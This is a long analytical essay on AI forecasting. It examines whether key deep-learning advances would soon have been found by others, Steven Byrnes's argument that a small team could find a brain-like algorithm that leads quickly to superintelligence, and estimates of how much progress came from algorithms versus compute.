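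Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree partly about what the difference between chimpanzees and humans implies for AI. Yudkowsky thinks a fairly small change in the brain produced an enormous change in ability, so a similar change in AI could do the same. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities could go unused for a long time. Alexander compares this to a company with excellent products that forgot to set up a sales department. Sales shoot up once it has one, but only because nobody was trying to sell before. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find such improvements early. Even so, Christiano gave a sudden takeoff about a one in three chance.

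### Who else had the ideas

People had published the backward pass long before 1986. Seppo Linnainmaa described it in his 1970 master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, as a way to calculate how rounding errors build up in a long computation. Paul Werbos developed a similar method in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard, and in the early 1980s he described how to use it on neural networks. Parker and LeCun were working on their own variants, so the field would probably have had backpropagation within a year or two even without Rumelhart and colleagues. But the history doesn't fit Christiano's account of timing very well. Linnainmaa's thesis came 42 years before AlexNet, and the people who could have used his method on neural networks didn't know about it. The idea spread in 1986 because Rumelhart and colleagues clearly demonstrated that hidden units learned something interesting.

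AlexNet had a close predecessor. In 2011, Dan Cireşan and colleagues at the Swiss research institute IDSIA published results from deep convolutional networks they had trained on GPUs. That year they won a contest for recognising German traffic signs, with about half the error rate of human test subjects. Krizhevsky and colleagues cited this work and compared the way they split AlexNet across two GPUs to one of its designs. Traffic signs are much easier than ImageNet, with 43 categories instead of 1,000, but the methods were much the same. By 2012, a team from Google and Stanford was also training neural networks on ImageNet. It used a different method and 1,000 machines, and correctly labelled about 16 percent of images in a test with some 22,000 categories. Since two other groups were working along similar lines, it's hard to believe that deep networks would have stayed unpopular in computer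 vision for many more years without AlexNet.

Residual networks had a rival that came out about seven months earlier. Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced highway networks in May 2015. Each block also has a shortcut, but a learned gate decides how much of the input to keep:

y = T × F(x) + (1 − T) × x,

where T is a number between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from x. If T is 0.1, the output is one tenth new and nine tenths old. Highway networks made it possible to train networks with 100 layers, but Srivastava and colleagues had not shown that such depth improved accuracy. He and colleagues got those gains with plain shortcuts, which have no gate to weaken the signal. This was a real improvement, but a small change to a published design, and other people might well have tried it.

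Attention, the transformer's main ingredient, was almost three years old when the transformer appeared. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had added it to a recurrent translation system in September 2014. In June 2016 Ankur Parikh and colleagues at Google used attention without a recurrent network for a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their system compared the words of the two sentences using attention and small ordinary networks, and got the best result to date with roughly a tenth as many weights as earlier systems. This counts less as evidence that others would soon have invented the transformer, because Jakob Uszkoreit co-wrote the 2016 paper and then proposed dropping the recurrent network for translation too.

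A team at Facebook was a more independent competitor. In May 2017, a month before the transformer paper, Jonas Gehring and colleagues published a translation system that replaced the recurrent network with convolution and kept some attention. Like the transformer, it could process all the words of a sentence at once during training. A version that combined several of these models held the best English-to-German score until the transformer beat it. Even without the transformer, the field would have had a fast, non-recurrent design in 2017, though perhaps not one that improved as much with scale.

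The case that others would soon have made the same advance is strongest for backpropagation, and fairly strong for AlexNet and residual networks. It is weaker for the transformer, because we know of nobody outside Google who was about to publish a language network built almost entirely on attention. Hindsight also makes all four cases look stronger. Once we know which idea mattered, we can easily find earlier papers that resemble it and forget the many papers from the same years that led nowhere. A researcher in 2016 could not have known that Parikh's paper was the one to build on.

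### How large a jump AlexNet made

A team can produce a large jump even if others were close behind. In a 2020 study, AI Impacts searched 37 technological trends for such jumps. It measured each jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Ten events each equaled more than a century of progress at that rate, including the first nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Some of the trends were ones where people had already suspected a jump, so large jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole.

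The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 25.8 percent in 2011, a drop of 2.4 percentage points. In 2012 AlexNet lowered it by another 10.5 points, equal to a little over four years of progress at the previous year's rate. But one year of earlier progress is very little to base a trend on.

The rate of progress also changed. In the year before AlexNet, the winning error rate fell by about 9 percent of its value. Between AlexNet's win in 2012 and that of residual networks in 2015, it fell by an average of 38 percent a year. Most of that later progress came from other teams using deep networks and more hardware. AlexNet gave the field a much faster way to improve, though its developers' own lead was fairly short. The study's measure captures only the initial jump, so it understates how much AlexNet mattered.

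People also disagree about whether we can learn anything about AI from other technologies. In the 2021 discussions, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, suggested starting from how often technologies in general produce sudden, large effects, which he put at around 5 percent for the sake of argument. He saw no feature of AI that should change the figure much. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that physics does not depend on what people find impactful. He thought we can learn very little about general intelligence from the history of steam engines and telescopes, because human intelligence has already transformed the world once. Shah's method gives a reasonable starting point for image recognition, where progress came from improving a familiar kind of system, but it is less convincing for a technology that might start to improve itself.

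### Later designs that match the transformer

If the transformer had never existed, researchers might have found something else that worked just as well. Several recent designs suggest this, because they revive the recurrent network in a form that a GPU can train in parallel.

The newer designs simplify how each state depends on the previous one. Suppose that for each word, the model multiplies the state by one number and adds another, and both numbers depend only on that word. If the first update halves the state and adds 2, and the second halves it and adds 3, together they quarter the state and add 4. A GPU can combine neighbouring updates this way without knowing the starting state, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. For 1,024 words, this takes about ten rounds instead of 1,024 steps.

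Bo Peng, an independent developer, built RWKV with a large group of collaborators. It used related methods, had reached 14 billion weights by 2023, and performed about as well as transformers of the same size. Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba in December 2023. In Mamba, each word helps determine how much of the earlier state to keep. A version with about 3 billion weights matched transformers twice its size. Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's two inventors, and his colleagues developed xLSTM (2024), which gives the LSTM a larger memory and removes some of the dependence on the previous state.

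These designs support Gwern Branwen's guess that recurrent networks could have worked at large scale, though only after substantial changes. But a recurrent state has a fixed size, so it has to leave things out as the text gets longer, whereas attention keeps a key and a value for every word. When Nvidia researchers compared models with 8 billion weights in 2024, those built only on Mamba's successor did well on many tasks but were poor at copying from their input, such as looking up a number in a long phone book. A hybrid with attention in a small fraction of its layers beat the pure transformer on all twelve standard tests.

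It's harder to say when anyone would have found these designs without the transformer. In November 2016, James Bradbury and colleagues at Salesforce published a partly parallel recurrent network that was up to 16 times faster than an LSTM, so the key trick was available before the transformer and people had a reason to develop it. But the designers of RWKV, Mamba and xLSTM had a known result to match, which is much easier than finding it first. The transformer had already convinced companies that very large language models were worth training, and researchers had spent years working out how to train them. So although the later designs are good evidence that the transformer was not the only possible solution, they do little to show that another would have arrived by 2018 or 2019.

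### Ideas that become harder to miss

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains how growing compute may itself make discoveries more likely. The essay compares methods by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the training compute needed to match an old one's performance. With a gain of 3, the new method needs a third as much compute. Some methods have the same gain in small and large training runs, but the gain from scale-dependent methods usually grows with the size of the run.

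The transformer's gain over the LSTM grows with scale. Forethought quotes estimates from the 2025 paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that put the gain at a factor of about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP, about 28 at 10¹⁷, and an extrapolated 91 or so at the scale of the 2017 transformer. On these numbers, the gain doubles each time training compute grows about eightfold.

Suppose a team builds the transformer badly and loses nine tenths of its advantage. At 10¹⁵ FLOP its gain is 0.6, so it looks worse than an LSTM and the team will probably give up on it. At 10¹⁷ the gain is 2.8, which is promising, and at the scale of 2017 it is about 9, which is hard to miss. Later discoverers therefore need much less judgement than early ones, who have to persist with an idea that barely works. Forethought concludes that even a terrible implementation of a transformer in 2026 would obviously beat an LSTM,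 so nobody could have prevented the transformer's discovery for very long.

The argument also applies to a later discovery about how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. OpenAI researchers published one recipe in 2020, and DeepMind published a better one, known as Chinchilla, in 2022. According to Forethought, the two are about equally good at 10²⁰ FLOP, but Chinchilla's gain is about tenfold or more in the largest runs. DeepMind found the better recipe not long after it began to matter, much as Christiano would expect, although some of the world's best-funded teams had used a wasteful one for two years.

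This supports Christiano's view of when advances arrive, but not Hanson's view of how large they are. If a few scale-dependent ideas produced most of the progress, as the 2025 paper argues, then progress did not mainly consist of thousands of small insights. The argument is also weaker for ideas whose gain stays constant at every scale. More compute lets researchers run more experiments on these ideas, but it doesn't make each experiment more informative.

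The argument also assumes that somebody tries the idea. With more compute, even a badly built transformer gets good results, but someone still has to think of building one. Many companies had enough compute in 2016 to notice the transformer's advantage, but none is known to have run the experiment.

The longer an idea goes undiscovered, the larger the lead it would give whoever finds it. Forethought gives the example of a method that would bring a threefold gain if found today but a hundredfold gain if found later and used in much larger training runs. If everyone else had still been using LSTMs in 2020, a company that alone had the transformer would have been much further ahead than Google was in 2017. Christiano's argument makes such long delays unlikely, but they would be very important if they happened.

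### What repeated discovery implies for the insight model

Parallel discovery weakens the claim that insights give their finders a lead. A team that keeps an idea secret gains little if another team publishes it seven months later. A more recent example is training language models to reason at length on problems whose answers a program can check, which Forethought thinks probably produced the greatest single leap of the last few years. OpenAI released its first model of this kind, o1, in September 2024 without explaining the method in detail. Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, described similar methods on the same day in January 2025. Seeing that the approach could work probably helped them, but they didn't need the details of OpenAI's method.

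The history strengthens the claim that small teams find the decisive ideas. Linnainmaa and Werbos each presented their work in a thesis, and the papers on highway networks and Bahdanau's attention had three authors each. Even if another small team could have replaced each of these, it doesn't follow that discovery takes a large community. Hanson needs that stronger conclusion, and the many earlier contributions behind each advance only partly support it.

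Repeated discovery may even suggest that there are few big ideas. Suppose two teams each find ten ideas at random. If there are 1,000 to find, the teams will usually have none in common. If there are 20, they will share about five on average. Ecologists similarly estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. But researchers don't search at random. They read the same papers and try the obvious next step, so their discoveries can overlap even when there are many ideas to find. The calculation is therefore only a weak argument for Yudkowsky's estimate of about ten.

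The record also contains only ideas that somebody found. It therefore offers plenty of evidence that an insight was within reach when several groups found it within a few years, but none when everyone has missed it for decades, even if a small team could use it tomorrow. Given the history of the four advances, the next idea of their kind will probably have several discoverers, but Yudkowsky can still say that he was waiting for a different kind of idea.

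## The view that the decisive insight has not yet been found

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks the basement scenario is still roughly right. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), subtitled "Brain in a box in a basement", he predicts that somebody will find a new kind of learning algorithm, and that superintelligence will follow with very little compute and very little further research. He estimates that more than 95 percent of people in AI safety and governance expect language models to develop gradually into superintelligence. If Byrnes is right, backpropagation, AlexNet, residual networks and the transformer neither confirm nor refute the insight model, because none of them is the idea that leads to general AI.

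### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes starts with the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. The units all run more or less the same learning algorithm and start out with random connections. For readers who doubt this, he argues from the whole brain instead. Its design must fit in a fairly small genome and changed little between chimpanzees and humans, yet it enabled humans to invent farming, science and computers, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah. He concludes that a compact general learning algorithm exists and that nobody knows how it works. Like Yudkowsky's argument from the genome, this doesn't show that the algorithm is easy to find. Byrnes accepts this, noting that decades of work and billions of dollars haven't uncovered it.

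Byrnes then argues that language models don't have this algorithm and get their abilities mostly from imitation. A model learns what people tend to write next and writes that itself. People learn differently. Someone who hears a remark they don't understand asks what it means instead of starting to repeat it. In Nicaragua, deaf children who had no grammatical language to copy created a new sign language. Byrnes doubts that a language model trained without any grammatical text would do anything similar. He expects imitation to bring models quickly to the level of existing human knowledge, after which it's unclear how to make them much better.

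A different algorithm could need far less compute. Based on his views about what the brain computes, Byrnes guesses that one gaming GPU could run a human-level AI at human speed and could also train it from scratch. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what leading language models used in 2022, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Ten H100s at full speed would finish in a little over three weeks, close to the couple of weeks he expects. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* put the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 15 times as much but still cost only about $200,000 in 2025. A small team could afford either amount if it had an algorithm as efficient as the brain's.

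Byrnes also expects that little research will be needed to get from a method that looks irrelevant to one that produces superintelligence. He guesses 0 to 30 person-years, compared with millions in the AI 2027 scenario. A system that can't copy human understanding has to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did in Go, and he thinks a system that could reach the human level this way could easily surpass it. He expects the jump to take two years at most, without the AI having to improve its own design, a process Yudkowsky had emphasised. He thinks the discovery is probably 5 to 25 years away.

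### The case for a slower transition

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied in a comment that people will build bad versions of the new algorithm before good ones. If the first working version needs a thousand times as much compute as a brain, a company with a large data centre could run it, but nobody could run it in a basement. Greenblatt expects such a system to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Developers might also combine the new method with language models, in which case it would first appear as an improvement to existing products.

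Greenblatt doubts that a simple core leads to quick progress. A 30-page guide could convey much of how language models work, he wrote, but developing them still took many years. Go programs also took years to pass through the human range. He estimated from the training of AlphaZero's predecessor that going from a skilled player to far above the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general he expects slower gains of about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase in compute around the level of top experts. The climb he described covers 5.5 standard deviations, which would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute if that rate held throughout. A team with barely enough compute for the human-level system would then have far too little for a superhuman one.

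Byrnes answered that early versions of the new method won't do anything language models can't already do, so it will attract little money or attention until it is almost finished. He also thinks that adding imitation would do harm, because if Alice automatically repeated whatever Bob said, she would learn less from him. He compared the new method to AlphaGo, and language models to the Go programs that came before it. As Greenblatt pointed out, this comparison implies that language models will do a large share of human work first, and that the new method will then surpass them by using vast computing resources, which doesn't much resemble a project in a basement.

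Another commenter argued from evolution, which can only build on changes that are useful one at a time. If the brain's algorithm consists of, say, twenty innovations, each should improve an AI somewhat, and each could take a long time to discover. But researchers don't have to find them in evolution's order, and in a different order the early ones may do nothing by themselves, just as a steam engine copied piece by piece may not move until the last piece is in place. The evolutionary argument therefore shows that a gradual path exists, but not that researchers will take it.

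Byrnes later looked for evidence in the history of language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since the transformer have made training perhaps ten times more efficient, not counting gains from better data, longer inputs and tuning for particular chips. He argues that if thousands of researchers found only that much in about eight years, then a field soon gets near the limit of a new method, so there should be little left to do once somebody has the right algorithm.

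He doesn't think the analogy is strong evidence, says he has never trained a language model, and calls it "a big 'if'" whether he is right. His first estimate was a factor of three to five, and he raised it to ten after readers objected that he had left things out.

Small gains could mean that the transformer was close to the best design of its kind from the beginning, or that researchers have overlooked much better ones. Byrnes believes they have overlooked at least one, since he thinks the cortex runs a far better, undiscovered algorithm. He avoids a contradiction by exempting new paradigms from the rule, but that reduces the rule to the claim that people quickly refine the ideas they already have. A factor of ten also matters, since it would cut a seven-month training run to three weeks. Byrnes expects researchers to gain such factors much faster when each experiment takes little compute.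 That seems reasonable, but it depends on his guess about compute.

### Whether the brain has a simple, undiscovered algorithm

If a much better method existed, it would be extremely valuable, so by Christiano's reasoning somebody should have found it already. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that people could have made many years earlier are rare in lucrative technologies. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat that caught on in 2025. A better example is causal inference, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. Byrnes also compared the search for a better method to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproven when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. In November 2026, AI helped to prove it. The case still shows that a problem can go unsolved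 for a very long time and then be solved. But AI's part in the proof makes it harder to believe Byrnes's prediction that language models would be research aids in the same class as Google.

Other critics think researchers already have most of the brain's algorithm. One commenter cited Beren Millidge, who has worked on both neuroscience and machine learning and wrote that machine learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter added that attention, small ordinary networks and gradient descent on large amounts of data already form a simple core. Since RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba only match the transformer, the commenter suspected that all of them share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. However, developers train all these designs in similar ways on similar text, so the bottleneck could equally be the training method that Byrnes wants to replace.

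A 12-year-old has heard about 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) attributes most of this difference to causes other than a better learning algorithm, although the difference looks like good evidence for one. Like Amodei, the essay points to what evolution has built into the brain, and it adds that people bring years of experience to any new task. In a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, players finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but needed more than 20 when the researchers disguised the objects in it. Children also take in sights, sounds and touch along with the words they hear. The essay concludes that most ways of closing the gap would take more compute than leading models now use. If so, an important idea could still be missing, but a team in a basement couldn't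 afford the compute to use it.

Byrnes replied that people born blind or deafblind are about as competent as anyone else, except where the missing sense matters directly. He thinks vision supplies over 99 percent of the brain's sensory data, so this is a good argument against explaining human intelligence by the sheer amount of data. It is weaker against the suggestion that the brain is simply a very large network, which Byrnes admits "hangs together" as a story even though he doesn't believe it. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern Branwen suggests that the main difference is in training, and proposes training extremely large networks on small, varied datasets while changing the weights in very big steps. The missing insight would then be a new way to train familiar networks.

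### Imitation, reinforcement learning and new mathematics

When developers train a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, the model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Nobody has to supply a solution, so a model could in principle learn something that no human has written down. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (July 2026), Byrnes argues that this kind of reinforcement learning (RL) is important in practice but still contributes far less than imitation.

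One piece of evidence is that people can still mostly read the reasoning that models write before they answer. Imitation keeps it readable, whereas RL usually rewards only the final answer, so Byrnes would expect a model shaped mainly by RL to drift towards gibberish. Another piece of evidence comes from a 2025 paper summarised in *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*. Models succeeded on a larger share of their attempts after RL, but with about 1,000 tries per problem, they solved more of the problems at least once before RL than after. That suggests RL mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. But researchers at Nvidia found that RL-trained models solved problems that the original models never solved.

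Byrnes has a plausible explanation for the Nvidia result. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, and the original model gets each one right 10 percent of the time. Its chance of solving the problem is 0.1²⁰, so nobody would ever see it succeed. If RL raises its accuracy on each step to 95 percent, the model solves the problem 36 percent of the time without having learned any new kind of step.

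This is a fair point, but it also shows how much RL can achieve with steps a model already knows. Most new proofs are new combinations of known steps. Byrnes also measures the two contributions in bits, where each bit is a doubling of the chance of success. If imitation raises the chance from one in 10¹⁰⁰ to one in a thousand, and RL raises it from there to 90 percent, then imitation supplied 322 bits and RL only about 10. By this measure, though, most of a mathematician's ability to prove theorems comes from having learned to write sentences, so measuring where an ability came from doesn't show how far it can go.

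Byrnes agrees that reinforcement learning can go far beyond human knowledge, citing AlphaZero, which surpassed centuries of Go and chess theory in 72-hour training runs. He doubts that language models have done anything comparable. In July 2026 he wrote that mathematicians who study AI-generated results can quickly understand them with concepts they already have. He compared this to learning somebody's name rather than spending years on a new subject.

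Much stronger results followed that autumn. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI took 88 hours, or about a century of work for a single agent, to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work, so it's unclear how much the agents relied on human ideas. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

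These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models only repeat what they have read, but Byrnes makes a subtler claim. He expects models to do best where they have plenty of human work to imitate and a program can check the answers, and mathematics offers both. He thinks they can't develop a field for years, with each new concept building on the last, as people did in going from early number theory to its most advanced modern branches. Solving a famous problem in a few days doesn't test that, but the results do leave the limit he proposes far beyond anything that would have looked like a limit in 2025.

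### Who is looking for the missing idea

Yann LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks, also considers language models a dead end, as he told a conference (Dina 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He left Meta in late 2025, after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist, and started AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The company works on world models, which learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings, including the effects of their own actions. LeCun's version predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel. Tech Times reports that papers from his circle in May 2026 supported the theory behind this approach but found that current models were still brittle. LeCun doesn't share Byrnes's fears and has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero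 concerns' about human extinction*).

Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's developers and a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024, thinks that scaling current language models brings diminishing returns and that their main weakness is poor generalisation, according to *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (Yu 余, 2026). In July 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest a reported $5 billion in SSI, and Sutskever said the company had research worth scaling up. SSI expects its computing power to grow tenfold within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). It had no product at the time, but a month later Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that it might soon show one. The product is meant to overcome the limited memory of existing models and adapt to each user in real time, according to *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד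 השקה* (Gilad גלעד, 2026).

SSI resembles the basement team in its size and secrecy. According to Zhidongxi (智东西), in *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026), it had raised $7 billion before the Nvidia deal, more than $200 million for each of the 33 employees listed on LinkedIn. Sutskever evidently believes a small group can find the missing idea, but he doesn't seem to believe the group can use it without a very large computer. If Byrnes were right about compute, AMI Labs could already pay for about 5,000 training runs at $200,000 each, and both companies would need the right algorithm more than additional hardware.

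### What would count against this view

In 2025, Byrnes made a fairly concrete prediction about the limits of language models. He wrote that they will never be able to write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars of annual revenue without human help.

Early in 2026 Byrnes suggested two more tests to Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates. If he spent a year inventing a strange and complicated programming language and kept it off the internet, he guesses he would be better at using it than a leading coding model. Anyone willing to spend a year on it could run this test. He also imagined millions of language models in a sealed virtual world for thousands of years with no new training data. People in a similar position invented language, science and an economy, but he thinks the models would not keep building on their own discoveries. Nobody can run this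 experiment, but in a smaller version, researchers could have models develop an invented branch of mathematics for several months and check whether the later results depend on concepts from the earlier ones.

Other parts of his view have become harder to test. He told Shapira that he used to say language models would plateau, but dropped the word because they can keep improving in many ways and still lack something. He also said he would probably have been surprised by how capable they had become. In July 2026 he admitted that it was "tricky" to turn the limit he has in mind into predictions about what future models will do. If he explains every new achievement by saying it was similar enough to the training data, no achievement can count against him. Tests with material that is new by design avoid this problem, because everyone can agree beforehand that the model hasn't seen it.

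Success with language models could not show that the brain lacks a compact learning algorithm. If a model built a billion-dollar company, a better algorithm might still be undiscovered, but finding it would no longer determine who built general AI first. Progress in neuroscience could test the rest of the argument. If researchers learned how the cortex works and found twenty separate mechanisms instead of one, or found that copying it takes a data centre, Byrnes would be wrong that general AI could be built in a basement, even if he were right about language models.

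Language models might also discover the new algorithm themselves. Byrnes doubts it, and says he isn't sure he would care, because he is mainly concerned with what happens after the discovery. But it would matter a great deal for the insight model, because the largest AI companies can run the most agents, so the decisive idea would probably come from one of them rather than a small team.

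## How much of the progress came from ideas and how much from compute

Byrnes expects the missing algorithm to need very little compute. Researchers have tried to measure how much compute known ideas save. Their estimates range from less than tenfold to more than 20,000-fold, partly because the same idea can save far more in a large training run than in a small one.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Most of these measurements use the compute-equivalent gain. If the old method reaches some error with C operations and the new method reaches the same error with C/f, the gain at C is f.

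Scaling laws show how the gain changes with C. Suppose the removable part of the error is aC^(−α) for the old method and bC^(−β) for the new one. The new method matches the old one when it uses C′ operations, where

bC′^(−β) = aC^(−α).

Solving for C′ gives C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β), so the gain is

C / C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β).

Only the last factor depends on compute. If α and β are equal, that factor is 1, and the new method saves the same proportion of compute in every run. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute as long as the two formulas hold.

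To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the new method has a tenfold gain at 10¹⁷ FLOP and 1 − α/β is 0.3. At 10²³ FLOP, a million times as much compute, the gain is 10 × (10⁶)^0.3, or about 630, even though the method itself hasn't changed.

This makes it hard to say what share of progress came from ideas. Suppose a field starts with the old method and 10¹⁷ FLOP, and ends with the new method and 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The old method would have needed 10²³ FLOP for the same result, so the total improvement is equivalent to a million-fold increase in compute. If compute grew before the field adopted the idea, compute accounts for a factor of 1,600 and the idea for the remaining 630. If the field adopted the idea first, while it still had only 10¹⁷ FLOP, the idea accounts for a factor of 27 and the later growth in compute for the remaining 37,000. On a logarithmic scale, where factors that multiply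 become amounts that add up, the idea's share is 47 percent in the first case and 24 percent in the second.

Some studies use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over all the orders in which the factors could be added. Here it would give the idea 35 percent of the credit. That is a reasonable way to divide credit, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the idea. In this example, the field would then have needed 630 times as much compute to get equally far.

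### Estimates from before 2025

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postal codes. The original took three days to train on a workstation, and the copy took 90 seconds on a laptop. The 1989 images no longer exist, so Karpathy used similar ones. His copy got 82 of 2,007 test digits wrong. Modern methods, including dropout and ReLUs, reduced the errors to 32, though training took almost four times as long. With the old methods and about seven times as many training images, the network made 54 errors. With both changes, it made 24.

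Separately, the methods removed 50 mistakes and the data removed 28, but together they removed only 58, because they fixed many of the same mistakes. Karpathy also noted that some later inventions, such as residual shortcuts, matter only in networks much larger than this one, which had fewer than 10,000 weights. He thought a time traveller to 1989 would soon have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

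Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained published image networks and measured how much compute each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. At the pace of Moore's law, hardware would have become 11 times more efficient over those seven years. The compute used in the largest training runs grew much faster than either, about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018.

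The 44-fold gain came in five steps, and the largest was a factor of 4.3. Hernandez and Brown credited several ideas, including batch normalisation, residual shortcuts and automated searches for better designs. They also pointed out that AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy before its developers stopped training it. If training had ended at that point, the gain would have been 30-fold.

Measuring only the compute needed to match AlexNet also leaves out part of what later ideas achieved. Ordinary residual networks never held the record for reaching AlexNet's accuracy with the least training compute, but they could reach far lower error rates than AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown thought that new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than efficiency gains.

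The best-known estimate for language is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a scaling law to about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023. In its formula, each year of better methods counts as enlarging the model and its training data by a fixed percentage. The paper found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, a reduction of about 22,000-fold over the period. Growing compute still contributed more to the overall improvement than better methods did.

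A similar study of image recognition shows how uncertain such a split can be. According to Ho and colleagues, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used Shapley values in 2022 to attribute 25 to 70 percent of the progress to algorithms, 30 to 55 percent to compute and 10 to 30 percent to data.

The 22,000-fold estimate assumes that everyone has equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho, the study's first author, called this assumption clearly false in a February 2026 review for Epoch AI. If the developers with the best methods also use the most compute, the fit can attribute the effect of one to the other. Ho cited an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate might be up to nine times lower.

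The preferred formula also assumes that a method's gain is the same at every scale. Versions that Ho and colleagues tested without this assumption fitted the data almost as well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which also estimates the pace of progress, makes the same assumption because there was too little data to test the alternative.

Byrnes explains why this matters in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose the whole field switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and afterwards changes only the amount of compute. If the transformer's advantage grows with scale, a formula like this one can show algorithms improving every year, even though they have stayed the same since 2018. A commenter doubted that the study made this mistake, because its data include models of different sizes from the same year, which should help to separate algorithmic progress from scale.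 But the commenter also noted that later models tend to be larger, which makes the separation very noisy.

### What experiments found

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by training old and new designs. Their 2026 revision changed the figures that Epoch AI and Forethought quote from the first version.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much worse it becomes. Starting from a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, they swapped in older parts and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Every part was worth less than a factor of two:

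| Newer part | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|
| SwiGLU in place of a smooth relative of the ReLU | 1.17 |
| Rotary position encoding in place of the 2017 method | 1.44 |
| Normalising before each attention step or small network instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, in place of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Newer schedules for the size of the training steps | Less than 1.05 |

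The parts helped even less in combination. The separate gains from the parts introduced since 2017 multiply to a factor of 3.55, but a transformer with all of them beat one with none of them by a factor of only 1.33. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of each design suit one another. A modern car with a Model T engine may drive worse than a Model T, so testing the engine this way would exaggerate how much the modern engine contributed.

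They took estimates for three other changes from earlier studies. One is mixture of experts, in which a transformer has many small networks after each attention step but uses only a few of them for each word, so it can have many more weights without doing more computation. They estimated a gain of about 2x from mixture of experts, up to 3x from better data, and about 1.6x from better ways of splitting text into fragments. Even with all three, the total gain at small scale is only about 76x.

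They then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on web text, the largest with 20 to 30 million weights. The removable error fell with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. By the formula above, the transformer's gain grows as C^0.28, so it doubles each time compute grows about twelvefold. The gain was 7.9-fold at a high error level and 29-fold at a lower one, which takes more compute to reach. Extending the curves to 2017 levels of compute gives a gain of about 77-fold. Ho and colleagues had attributed a factor of 60 to the same switch from LSTMs to transformers.

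A transformer with parts from around 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, so transformers had nearly all of the steeper slope from the beginning. The paper treats the later parts as giving the same gain at every scale. This slightly oversimplifies, because even a difference of 0.004 in the exponent would nearly double that gain over a millionfold increase in compute, but the LSTM's disadvantage is far larger.

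### The Chinchilla correction

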